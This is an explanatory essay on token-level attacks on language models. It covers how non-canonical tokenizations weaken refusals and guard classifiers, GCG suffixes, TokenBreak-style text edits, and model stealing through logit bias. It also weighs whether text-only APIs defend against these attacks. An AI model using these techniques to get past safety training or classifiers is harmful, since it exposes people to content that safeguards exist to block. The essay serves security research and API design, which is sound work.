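# Restricting API users to text as a defence against token-level attacks on language models: what it blocks and what it costs

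## How text becomes tokens, and how that can be exploited

A large language model works with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, which are units such as a word, part of a word or a single character, and gives each one its token ID, the number that stands for that token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is a fixed list of every token the model can handle. For Qwen3.8, a Chinese model family, the list has 248,320 entries, according to *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*, a 2026 research agenda on the forum LessWrong. Converting text to token IDs is called encoding. The model's reply is also a series of token IDs, which the tokenizer converts back into text in a step called decoding.

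Developers who build on a commercial model usually reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Some APIs are text-only, meaning that they accept only strings of text, which the provider tokenizes. An API can also offer token-level access, which lets the customer send token IDs, receive them, or both. This choice became a security question when *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) showed that a model may answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse if the same text is encoded with different token IDs.

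### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression technique from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled words outside it poorly, such as names or long German compounds. Splitting rare words into familiar pieces let the systems represent them.

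A BPE tokenizer learns its vocabulary from training text. It starts with single characters (in today's models, usually single bytes) and counts every pair of neighbouring tokens. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, records the join as a merge rule, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the engineers chose in advance.

To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merge rules in the order in which it learned them, until no rule applies any more. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a training text of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Leaving aside a marker they use for the end of a word, the tokenizer learns three rules:

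1. l + o → lo
2. lo + w → low
3. e + r → er

To tokenize "lower", which is not among the four words, the tokenizer starts from [l, o, w, e, r]. Rule 1 gives [lo, w, e, r], rule 2 gives [low, e, r] and rule 3 gives [low, er]. The rules and their order never change, so the tokenizer always splits "lower" into [low, er].

### One string, many token sequences

The vocabulary in this example contains l, o, w, e, r, lo, low and er, so [low, er] is only one of the ways to spell "lower". A short program can count them all by going through the word from left to right. At each letter, it finds every token that could end there, looks up the number of ways to segment the text before each of those tokens, and adds those numbers together. The count starts at 1 because there is one way to segment an empty string.

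| Letters so far | Tokens that can come last | Number of segmentations |
|---|---|---|
| l | l | 1 |
| lo | o, lo | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| low | w, low | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| lowe | e | 3 |
| lower | r, er | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The six segmentations of "lower" are [low, er], [low, e, r], [lo, w, er], [lo, w, e, r], [l, o, w, er] and [l, o, w, e, r]. "Low" has three segmentations and "er" has two, and no token includes letters from both parts, so the whole word has 3 × 2 = 6.

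BPE tokens do not normally run across the space between two words, so each added word multiplies the number of possible segmentations by its own count. The total therefore grows exponentially with the length of the text. The word "lower" repeated ten times has 6 to the power of 10 segmentations, about 60 million, and repeated twenty times it has more than 3 quadrillion.

Real vocabularies are far larger than this one, so most words can be split in more ways. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" using the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split the paper's abstract.

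The canonical tokenization of a string is the sequence that the tokenizer produces for it. Any other sequence that decodes to the same string is a non-canonical tokenization. Geh and colleagues give the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer encodes as [p, enguin]. The vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so [peng, uin] is an equally valid sequence that decodes to the same word.

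*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses τ for encoding and κ for decoding. Encoding a string and then decoding it always returns the original string, so κ(τ(x)) = x for every string x. But decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result does not always return the original sequence. For example, [peng, uin] decodes to "penguin", which encodes to [p, enguin]. A sequence v is canonical exactly when τ(κ(v)) = v. Converting tokens to text and back therefore preserves the text but replaces any non-canonical segmentation with the canonical one. This matters for both blocking attacks and training models.

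Models learn almost entirely from canonical sequences but do not always produce them. In the 2024 paper, Geh and colleagues let models generate text freely and found that the share of fully canonical output fell as the text got longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English. Sometimes the split a model rates as more probable looks more sensible than the tokenizer's. Google's Gemma tokenizer cuts "tongueless" into [tong, uel, ess], but the Gemma model gave that sequence a probability of about 0.47 and [tongue, less] about 0.52.

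### Control tokens, and two ways of sending a request

A chat with a model contains instructions from the company that runs the service, messages from the user, earlier answers, and perhaps the result of a web search. The model reads all of this as one flat sequence of token IDs, in which a small reserved set of tokens, called control tokens, marks where one part ends and the next begins (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026, *Nameless Tokenization*). The chat template is the fixed pattern that arranges control tokens around the text. A template might put one control token before the company's instructions, another after them, and a third at the start of the user's turn. Among the models Yang and colleagues examined, the template of Llama 3.1 8B uses four control tokens and that of Gemma 4 31B uses thirteen.

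When a customer sends text, the provider's server fills in the template and runs the tokenizer, so the customer controls the wording but not which tokens represent it. For example, Llama 3 will receive "Penguin" as [p, enguin], and the customer can't choose a different split. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a toolbox for testing models' resistance to attack, describes this arrangement as typical for hosted models.

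A customer who sends token IDs bypasses the server's tokenizer. Unless the provider adds its own checks, the customer can send "penguin" as [peng, uin] or as single letters, and can put a control token where the template never would. Customers restricted to text can sometimes forge control tokens too, because many tokenizers convert a control token's written form into the token itself. Yang and colleagues propose a change to the tokenizer to stop such forgeries, but they say that no defence inside the tokenizer covers a customer who supplies token IDs directly.

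### What a different segmentation does to meaning

An attack through segmentation works only if the model still follows the request. One might expect the attack to fail, because a model that has seen "penguin" as [p, enguin] throughout its training has little obvious reason to know what [peng, uin] means.

Geh and colleagues first checked this on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run: Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion) and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 (7 billion). They wrote 15 increasingly hard multiple-choice questions, starting with the capital of France, and randomly re-split each question into tokens. They sorted the results by distance from the canonical tokenization, which is roughly the number of tokens in the new sequence that are not in the canonical one. For example, [peng, uin] is at distance two from [p, enguin].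 Accuracy fell gradually as distance increased, and segmentations close to the canonical one did little harm.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test than the fifteen-question study, with 20 benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow instructions). When prompts were split into random non-canonical tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When each character was its own token, the three kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Performance fell further as the pieces got smaller, which agrees with the smaller study.

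### What it does to refusals

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Geh and colleagues tested whether these refusals survive a change of tokenization as well as the meaning of the text does. They first tokenized a single harmful request in different ways at random and found that the canonical tokenization tended to produce the least harmful answers. On Llama 3, answers became more harmful as the tokenization moved further from the canonical one, then less harmful again, perhaps because the most distant tokenizations no longer conveyed the request as well. On OLMo 2, which preserved meaning better in their tests, harmfulness mostly kept rising with distance.

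The main experiment used three public collections of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). The researchers compared the canonical tokenization of each request with a non-canonical one chosen for its ability to weaken refusals. They collected 32 responses for each attack and scored them with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates each response from 0 to 1. A high score means the model did not refuse and its answer was accurate and to the point.

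StrongREJECT gives a low score when a model neither refuses nor says anything useful. This matters here because strange input might only confuse the model, and a cruder grader could count the confused output as a successful attack.

| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | .023 → .275 | .176 → .517 | .272 → .451 |
| Gemma 2 | .020 → .150 | .042 → .104 | .219 → .290 |
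| OLMo 2 | .015 → .214 | .036 → .238 | .231 → .370 |

*Average StrongREJECT scores from Geh and colleagues, with the canonical tokenization before the arrow and the selected non-canonical one after it.*

All nine scores rose. On AdvBench they rose about 12-fold for Llama 3, 7.5-fold for Gemma 2 and 14-fold for OLMo 2, though from very near zero. On Masterkey, where scores were already higher under normal conditions, they rose by a third to two thirds.

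A second measure helps interpret the score of .275. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and counted how often it gave a 5. For Llama 3 on AdvBench, that share rose from 1.06% to 23.65%. It rose from 0.29% to 10.79% for OLMo 2 and from 0.55% to 6.14% for Gemma 2. Most attempts still failed to get the worst kind of answer, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success and, at these rates, would soon get it.

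The paper also compares the method with three established attacks, which change the wording by adding text to the request or wrapping it in a fictional scene. On Llama 3, changing the segmentation alone beat all three on every dataset. It did not do so on the other two models, where one older attack scored .429 on Gemma 2 with AdvBench and another scored .447 on OLMo 2. The method can also be combined with an attack that changes the wording. One such attack scored .239 by itself on OLMo 2 and .670 in combination. On Llama 3, the combinations did worse than segmentation alone. The researchers suggest that Llama 3's safety training might already have covered the older attacks.

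Requests of this kind are also hard to spot afterwards, because a log that stores only text will show an ordinary sentence, with no odd suffix or cover story to alert a reviewer. Geh and colleagues found that two guard classifiers, separate models that screen prompts for harmful content, also let more of the requests through.

A further experiment tested a form of prompt injection in which an attacker attached a hostile instruction to an innocent user's message. The researchers tried 440 combinations of request, hostile instruction and target response, with 64 responses for each. The model obeyed the hostile instruction more often when that instruction had a non-canonical tokenization.

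### Whether newer models behave the same way

Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 were released in 2024, and the comprehension test used versions that were small even then. Several groups have since studied non-canonical tokenization, but they have mostly measured whether models can still do their tasks rather than whether they still refuse harmful requests.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested somewhat newer models in 27 languages. Random segmentations lowered performance by an average of 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 23.7% for the older Llama 3.1 8B. English was affected comparatively little, while languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces suffered more. Ghosh and Jyothi note that the safety bypass has been demonstrated only in English, but they did not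 test refusals. Steger and colleagues did not test refusals either. They found that random segmentations cut the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%, and that training on varied tokenizations reduces the damage.

Less is known about the strongest commercial models. *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* was written without knowledge of any evidence on whether frontier models share the sensitivity seen in smaller ones. Outsiders can hardly test this, because users of closed models cannot choose how their prompts are tokenized.

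Newer models' better comprehension scores could mean that they are safer or that they are easier to attack. If a model treated all segmentations of a string alike, it would refuse [peng, uin] whenever it refused [p, enguin], and the attack would fail. If its comprehension carried over to new segmentations but its refusals did not, it would be easier to attack than earlier models because it would lose less of the meaning. Distinguishing these cases requires testing refusals.

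### Why refusals weaken when meaning survives

These results are puzzling because a model that understands a harmful request in an unusual segmentation well enough to answer it should also be able to recognize that the request is harmful.

Geh and colleagues suggest that these attacks work because of how companies train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of it, and what it learns about a string carries over to many other segmentations of that string. Safety training comes later and uses comparatively little data, which they think is too little for refusal to carry over as widely. The model learns to refuse the canonical version of a request and versions close to it, but it can also understand more distant versions that it hasn't learned to refuse. They conclude that a full repair might require building safety into pretraining.

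This is a hypothesis that the experiments were not designed to test. In the slides for the paper, Geh and colleagues say they do not yet know why learning spreads across segmentations, and mention misspellings as one possible cause. Training text contains many typos, so a model may have learned to understand broken-up words.

Later work supports parts of the account and complicates others. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B's internal states for different segmentations of the same prompts over the course of its training. The differences shrank during pretraining in nearly all the layers they examined, but did not disappear. This would be expected if pretraining spreads meaning across segmentations.

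But Jain and colleagues also found that performance on coding problems with non-canonical prompts improved sharply right after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, in which a model learns from example instructions and responses. Zheng and colleagues saw the same jump. The models they tested replied fluently to character-by-character prompts after fine-tuning, whereas before it their replies were garbled and misspelled, though they sometimes showed that the model had understood the gist.

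Supervised fine-tuning is also a small stage and normally uses only canonical tokenizations. If the fluent answering it teaches carries over to other segmentations, a shortage of data cannot be the whole reason that refusal training carries over so poorly. Zheng and colleagues offer an interpretation that eases this tension. They argue that the model already understands the prompt before fine-tuning but treats it as misspelled text and imitates the mistakes, and that fine-tuning stops it from copying the prompt's style. In that case the understanding does come from pretraining, as the hypothesis requires. An experiment that varied the amount of safety training and measured refusals under many segmentations would settle the matter, but none of these groups ran one.

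### The case for accepting only text

If the cause lies in training, a repair is slow and expensive. A provider that serves its model through an API can respond much more quickly by accepting only strings, a defence that Geh and colleagues mention briefly. The provider's own tokenizer then chooses the segmentation, and the attacker cannot submit another. Geh and colleagues' method is also harder to use on closed models because it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, and many companies restrict access to those.

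They raise two objections to the restriction. First, some users may need token-level access for fine-tuning (further training of a model on their own data) or for computing embeddings (vectors that represent a passage of text, useful for search). Second, the restriction does not protect open-weight models, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can feed it any token IDs.

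## Three positions on giving users token access

Given the objections that Geh and colleagues raise, a model provider has three options. It can accept only text, and leave customers who work with token IDs to find another way. It can keep token-level access but check what customers send, or offer that access only to some of them. Or it can retrain the model so that segmentation no longer affects its refusals. A provider could combine all three, but their supporters disagree about what is at fault and who should bear the burden of dealing with it.

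Model providers express their view mostly through the APIs they sell, and the builders of training software express theirs in manuals, so much of the evidence for what each side wants comes from technical documentation.

### Accept only text

Most customers have no use for token IDs. Someone who builds a customer-service chatbot writes the instructions in words, and the chatbot's users read its answers in words. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that its Chat Completions API, which takes a list of messages, accounted for 97% of the use of its GPT models through the API. Customers could send token IDs only to the older Completions API, so token IDs accounted for at most 3% of that use. The true share was probably much smaller, because the older API also accepted ordinary text. The figure supports the claim that most customers would lose nothing with a text-only interface, though token IDs may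 matter a great deal to some of the others.

The restriction also gives the provider less to defend. A request of a few sentences has more segmentations than anyone could test, so a provider that accepts token IDs can check refusals on only a tiny fraction of what a customer might send. If it accepts only strings, it needs to test just one segmentation of each request, the one that safety training covered. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that closed models that take no raw token sequences "inherently prevent" their attack.

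OpenAI's 2023 announcement makes a related argument, that separating a developer's instructions from a stranger's text should lower the risk of prompt injection. When a developer puts both into one long string, the model has to tell them apart. In a chat API, each message has a role, such as system or user, and the provider's server marks the boundaries. With token input, the developer has to place the boundary marks, and a mistake could let the stranger's text pass for an instruction.

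Text also has the practical advantage that customers can keep their software unchanged when the provider changes its tokenizer. Customers who send token IDs must update theirs, because the same ID stands for different text in different vocabularies.

Protection against re-segmented prompts seems to have been a by-product of the move to text-only interfaces. OpenAI made its announcement in 2023, before Geh and colleagues published their attack in 2025. OpenAI's other reasons were that structured prompts often gave better results and that it wanted to use its computing capacity more efficiently. A provider that already has a text-only interface therefore gets this protection with little extra effort, but the spread of such interfaces is weak evidence that providers consider token input dangerous.

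### What the main APIs accept

The largest American providers all take text rather than token IDs at their main endpoints (the addresses where customers' programs send requests). OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its Responses API, lists text, images and files as possible inputs. The input is either a single string or a list of items, which can include earlier answers and tool results. In Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the content of each message is a string or a list of typed blocks, such as text or images. Google's Gemini API similarly divides messages into parts such as text, images and files.

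The providers differ more in what they send back. On request, OpenAI's Responses API returns log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token of its answer. These come with each token's text and bytes, but not its ID, so the customer can see how the answer was split into tokens. Anthropic offers no equivalent setting. OpenAI's setting gives customers some information about tokens, but it does not let them choose how a prompt is split, which is the method Geh and colleagues used.

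### OpenAI's Completions API

OpenAI's first public interface for its language models, the Completions API, was more permissive. According to its reference page, *Create completion*, the prompt can be a string, a list of strings, a list of token IDs or a list of such lists. A customer could therefore send the tokens [peng, uin] in place of [p, enguin].

OpenAI launched this API in June 2020 and began to wind it down in July 2023. It labelled the API "legacy", said it had no plans to release new models there, and made the last update that same month, according to its developer guide. The reference page lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002 for the endpoint. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut down all three on 28 September 2026, according to its *Deprecations*, which lists them among older models with declining usage. By November 2026 they were no longer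 on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having happened on time.

The endpoint stayed partly open after that date. OpenAI gave customers until 23 October to stop using their fine-tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002. The same deadline applied to several GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models with names ending in "-completions", a suffix that suggests they ran on the same endpoint. Newer models may also use it. The documentation for LiteLLM, a program that gives developers one interface to many providers, includes a set-up that sends requests for gpt-5.4-mini to the old endpoint. OpenAI recommends that model as a replacement for the three it closed.

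OpenAI's reference page still lists token IDs among the permitted prompts, so a developer may still be able to send chosen tokens to a fairly recent OpenAI model, unless the company blocks this in practice. The LiteLLM example shows how to reach the model but not which kinds of prompt it accepts, so it doesn't establish whether this works.

### Keep token access, with checks or limits

The people who build software for training and running models see token IDs as part of the data. Microsoft's Agent-lightning trains AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools) on records of their own work. Its manual, *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning*, explains why text records are not good enough.

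In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes the tokens chosen in successful attempts more likely. If the record of an attempt contains only text, the program has to tokenize it again, and the result may differ from the model's original tokens. In Microsoft's example, a model writes "HAVING" as [H, AVING], and the tokenizer later splits the same text into [HAV, ING]. The program then adjusts the probabilities of two tokens that the model never chose.

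Microsoft describes two other ways the record can go wrong. First, different programs may use different chat templates for the same model, which changes the text around the messages. Second, when an agent asks to use a tool, the server converts the written request into a structured object, which the training program later turns back into text. These conversions can change the spacing. Some servers also silently correct errors in the request, which removes the model's mistakes from the record, so training cannot correct them.

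Microsoft compared the two methods with all other settings equal and found that training on re-encoded text was less stable and less accurate than training on the saved token IDs. The test was small, with two runs of the re-encoded version. Because all three problems can occur together, we can't tell from it how much of the damage came from segmentation alone, but it does show that these developers' concern is practical.

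Some developers have changed their tools to return or save tokens. Microsoft first modified vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, to return token IDs. Microsoft and the vLLM team then built the feature into vLLM, and since version 0.10.2 developers can request the IDs along with an ordinary chat reply. Tinker, a training service, also saves the tokens the model generates.

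Microsoft's feature concerns output tokens, whereas a segmentation attack depends on input tokens. With vLLM's option, an agent sends ordinary messages, and the server tokenizes them and includes the token IDs of both the prompt and the answer in its reply. A commercial provider could do the same and still refuse token IDs as input. Customers would then have an exact record of the model's input and output tokens but could not choose how to split a prompt. But a customer who wanted to train the provider's model on that record would have to send the tokens back.

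A provider that accepts token input could check it by decoding the customer's token IDs, encoding the resulting text again and comparing the two sequences. If they differed, the provider could reject the request or substitute the re-encoded, canonical sequence. Geh and colleagues call re-encoding all inputs an "obvious" defence, though an imperfect one. It also creates a problem for people who train models, because models sometimes produce non-canonical sequences themselves. A strict check would reject [H, AVING] even in an accurate record of the model's own output, and a check that replaced it with [HAV, ING] would bring back the problem that Microsoft describes.

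The alternative is to limit token access, for instance by accepting tokens only from customers whose identity the provider has verified, or only for training and not for ordinary chat. The people who need the feature most would keep it, but the provider would have to decide whom to trust.

Microsoft wrote the manual mainly for people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and its case is strongest for them. They control the server, so token access exposes nobody else to an attacker. The manual takes no position on whether a company should offer the same access to strangers. Microsoft notes that most agents rely on chat APIs and cannot convert text to tokens themselves, which fits the claim that ordinary customers do not need token IDs.

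### Repair the model

Geh and colleagues blame the model's safety training. They say that none of the usual safety methods takes non-canonical tokenizations into account. These methods include fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

On this view, a text-only interface keeps customers from triggering the fault but doesn't fix it. If a refusal depends on how the tokenizer divides a sentence, the model may have learned to recognize the usual form of a harmful request rather than the harm in it. Other unusual forms might then get past it too, and some of those could be ordinary text, which no interface rule would stop.

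Results for guard classifiers give this worry some support. Geh and colleagues selected segmentations to weaken the refusals of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, then tried them on Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two classifiers that use the same tokenizers as those models.

| Classifier | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 3.27% → 16.15% | 9% → 16% | 33.33% → 55.56% |
| ShieldGemma | 53.27% → 63.27% | 79% → 86% | 80% → 86.67% |

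*Share of harmful requests that each classifier wrongly passed as safe, with the canonical tokenization before the arrow and the non-canonical one after it.*

The researchers had not tuned these segmentations to fool the classifiers, yet both classifiers missed more requests on every dataset than when the requests were in their normal form. A weakness that appears in separately trained safety systems is unlikely to come from one company's way of teaching refusals. But segmentation accounts for the smaller part of ShieldGemma's misses, since that classifier missed more than half of the requests even in their normal form. Geh and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to call questions safe.

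The problem with this position is that nobody has yet shown a repair that works. Geh and colleagues did not test their proposal to build safety into pretraining, and Steger and colleagues, who trained models on varied tokenizations, did not measure refusals. If the repair has to happen in pretraining, the provider must wait for its next model. Someone who believes in repair therefore has good reason to accept a text-only interface in the meantime, and to object only if the provider treats it as a substitute for repair.

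### An earlier restriction: logit bias and log-probabilities

Providers have taken away low-level controls before. In 2024 OpenAI restricted the combined use of two features, logit bias and log-probabilities.

Logit bias lets a customer make particular tokens more or less likely to appear in an answer. The customer lists token IDs, each with a number from −100 to 100, and the API adds that number to the model's score for the token before choosing the next token. At the extremes, this bans a token or forces the model to use it. Logit bias is one of the few settings in which OpenAI's customers handle token IDs directly. Log-probabilities show how likely the model's top candidate tokens were at each position, for up to five candidates in the Completions API.

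Together, the two features revealed more than either did alone, because a customer could use a bias to bring almost any token into the reported list. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. They warned the affected companies before publishing and report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

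OpenAI kept both features and still lists them for the Completions API, but the reference page has no description of the change or a reason for it. The explanation comes from the researchers. Most customers could carry on as before. A researcher who had used a bias to find the probability of an unlikely token could now get probabilities only for the most likely tokens, or had to switch to an open-weight model.

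OpenAI's response is the closest precedent for restricting token input, because it changed what customers could do after a published attack. The change was also narrow, restricting only the dangerous combination. But Carlini and colleagues had attacked commercial models and taken something belonging to the provider. The evidence for segmentation attacks comes from small open-weight models, which gives a commercial provider less reason to act.

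### An earlier removal: prefilled answers

In February 2026, Anthropic removed prefilling, a feature that let developers write the beginning of Claude's answer and have the model continue from there. In one of Anthropic's examples, the developer gives Claude a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun and starts the answer with "The best answer is (". Claude then adds only "B)".

From Claude 4.6 onwards, a request that ends with a prefilled answer produces an error. Older models still accept such requests, and developers can still place complete answers earlier in a conversation. Anthropic's launch notes, *Claude 4.6 的新功能* ("What's new in Claude 4.6"), list the removal as a breaking change but give no reason. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that developers no longer need prefilling for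 most of its uses. The guide also suggests a replacement for each common use.

| What developers used prefilling for | What Anthropic suggests instead |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON | The structured outputs feature, or a plain request for the format |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly, with any leftover introduction removed afterwards |
| Getting past unnecessary refusals | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
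| Continuing an interrupted answer | A new message that quotes the end of the answer and asks Claude to go on |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages or supplied through tools |

Some of these replacements give developers as much control as the original. Structured outputs, for example, constrain the answer to a given format. Others are requests that the model may not follow exactly, so a developer who asks Claude to continue a quoted sentence has less control than one who wrote the opening words of the answer.

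Although Anthropic's stated reason for removing prefilling concerns convenience, the removal also affected how it judged misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, describes an automated auditor, a model that looks for bad behaviour in other models. Anthropic let the auditor keep prefilling because it helps a little in getting the audited model to describe itself. But it instructed the model that scores the audits not to count behaviour prompted by an unfinished answer as an opportunity for real-world misuse, since the public can no longer prompt it that way. Anthropic's own testers therefore still have a method that outside researchers using the public API have lost.

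Anthropic has since narrowed its API further. Developers can no longer force Claude Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 to use a tool, and Anthropic again points them to features that control the output format.

Anthropic ended prefilling because more capable models can produce the right format when asked, so developers have less need to write the first words of the response. That reason would not justify a ban on token IDs, because a training program needs the exact tokens the model produced, however capable the model is, and prompting can't supply them.

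### What the choice depends on

The case for accepting only text depends on how much this blocks and how much customers lose. It stops customers from choosing how a prompt is split into tokens, but if attackers can get similar results by typing ordinary characters, customers would give up token access for little gain. The loss could be small if most customers who need token IDs only need to receive them, and much larger if they also need to send them.

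Supporters of continued token access have to show that checking users' tokens would work as well as banning token input. The check would have to distinguish an attacker's [peng, uin] from a model's own [H, AVING], which is difficult because both fail the same test. It is also unclear how much any rule about API input can achieve once anyone can freely download a capable model.

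## What a text-only interface blocks and what it leaves open

A text-only interface prevents customers from choosing how their text is split into tokens, because the tokenizer does that. This protection doesn't depend on the quality of the model's safety training. But customers can still change the tokens by changing the text.

### Why customers cannot choose the segmentation

Let s be the whole rendered conversation, meaning all the messages together with the text that the chat template puts around them. The server encodes s, so the model receives τ(s). Whatever the customer types, the model's input is always a sequence that the tokenizer produces for some string. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, call the set of all such sequences D:

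D = {τ(s) : s is any string}

No non-canonical tokenization belongs to D. To prove this, suppose that v decodes to s but differs from τ(s), and that some string t encodes to v. Decoding always reverses encoding, so v must decode to t. Then t and s are the same string, and v is τ(s). This contradicts the assumption, so no string encodes to v. In the penguin example, the only string that could produce [peng, uin] is "penguin", and Llama 3's tokenizer turns that into [p, enguin].

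The proof assumes only that the tokenizer always gives the same output for the same string and that decoding that output restores the string. It therefore applies to any tokenizer with these properties, whether or not it uses byte-pair encoding.

D is also a tiny part of what a customer could send as token IDs. Vieira and colleagues point out that the canonical share of all token sequences up to a given length shrinks exponentially as that length grows. A text-only interface therefore rules out nearly every possible token sequence. This gives only limited protection, because customers can still send any text and one encoding of it will reach the model.

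The same argument applies to attacks that recover changed or deleted facts rather than bypass refusals. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods for changing or deleting a particular fact in a trained model, for example to remove someone's personal information. Across five open-weight models, 38.6% of alternative tokenizations of a question brought back the answer that the method was supposed to have replaced or removed. The attacker in this study sends raw token IDs and reads the model's internal activations. A company that hosts an edited model behind a text-only interface prevents both. The old fact may still be in the model, but customers can ask about it only in the tokenization that the editing method targeted.

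### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that customers can reach the model only through a server that does all the encoding. If another endpoint, such as OpenAI's older Completions API, accepts token IDs for the same model, an attacker will use that endpoint instead. A provider that relies on the restriction therefore has to check every route to the model, including old endpoints and those run by any partner company that hosts it.

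The server also has to join pieces of text before it encodes them. The small tokenizer described earlier has three rules, which produce "lo", "low" and "er". If a message arrives as "lo" and "wer" and the server joins the pieces first, the model receives [low, er]. If the server encodes each piece separately and then joins the results, the model receives [lo, w, er], a non-canonical tokenization of "lower". Some APIs accept a message as a list of text blocks, so a server that encoded the blocks one by one would give customers back some control over segmentation.

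The tokenizer change proposed by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem. It inserts the template's control tokens directly as IDs and encodes everything between two control tokens as a single run, so the segmentation cannot shift where the template's text meets a message. The model's input is then no longer exactly τ(s) for the whole conversation, but each run is canonical and the customer still cannot choose how its text is split. The proof gives no protection against a customer who types the written form of a control token, since that text is part of s like any other.

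Finally, the proof covers only what the customer sends. While writing an answer, a model also reads the tokens it has already written, and these are not always canonical. If the server saves those tokens for the next turn instead of re-encoding the conversation, they stay in the input. Customers do not normally choose them, although a setting such as logit bias gives some influence. This influence is much weaker than writing a whole prompt in tokens, and the attack that Geh and colleagues published does not use it.

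### Changing the tokens by changing the text

An attacker can make the small tokenizer break up "lower" by typing "lo wer", which it encodes as [lo], a space and [w, er]. This is the canonical encoding of what the attacker typed, so a text-only interface accepts it, and most readers would still recognize the word. Typing errors, stray punctuation and unusual capitalization can have similar effects.

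The attacker has not obtained the segmentation [lo, w, er], but has come close by visibly changing the text. Unlike a pure segmentation attack, this leaves a trace in the logs. The provider's safety team can type the same text to see what the model does, and can include misspelled requests in safety training. Each edit also risks making the request harder for the model to understand.

*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that small edits to text can also mislead some guard classifiers by changing how their tokenizers split it. The classifiers it tested that used a Unigram tokenizer were unaffected. Similarly, *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that inserting emoji into text made Llama Guard unreliable, while the new guard it proposes remained reliable. A provider can therefore reduce this weakness by choosing a different classifier, but not by restricting users to text.

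### Which token sequences text can produce

Some attacks combine the two approaches. In the best-known, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for tokens that make the model less likely to refuse. The search works with token IDs, but the attacker can decode them into text, usually meaningless, and send that through a text-only interface. The attack arrives intact only if the provider's tokenizer turns the text back into the same tokens.

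Researchers call a token sequence reachable if some string produces it. By the proof above, the only string that could produce it is the one it decodes to.

Even a single token can be unreachable. Suppose engineers added "wer" to the small vocabulary by hand, without a merge rule that builds it. The tokenizer would still encode "wer" as [w, er], so no text would produce the new token. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) tests for this by encoding a token's own text. If the result is not that token, the merge rules cannot produce the token from any input. Some tokenizers can still produce such a token because they skip the merge rules when a whole word matches a vocabulary entry. A customer with token-level access could send an unreachable token anyway, and the token would not have appeared in the model's training data, because the training text went through the same tokenizer.

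Vieira and colleagues proved that, under byte-pair encoding, a token sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical. A program can therefore check a sequence of a thousand tokens by checking each of its 999 neighbouring pairs. The rule assumes that every token in the vocabulary passes the single-token test.

The result is hard to guess by eye. GPT-2's tokenizer turns [th, e] into [the], but it leaves [th, x] unchanged because no rule joins those two tokens. It also turns [Th, ing] into [T, hing], although the first split looks more natural. The result depends on the order of the merge rules rather than on which pieces are longest or most sensible.

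The pair rule explains an easy mistake to make when testing attacks. Suppose a request ends in "lo" and a search has found the suffix [w, er].

| Text | Tokens found by the search | Tokens after decoding and encoding |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request: "lo" | [lo] | [lo] |
| Suffix: "wer" | [w, er] | [w, er] |
| Both together: "lower" | [lo, w, er] | [low, er] |

*Each part survives on its own, but the combined sequence does not.*

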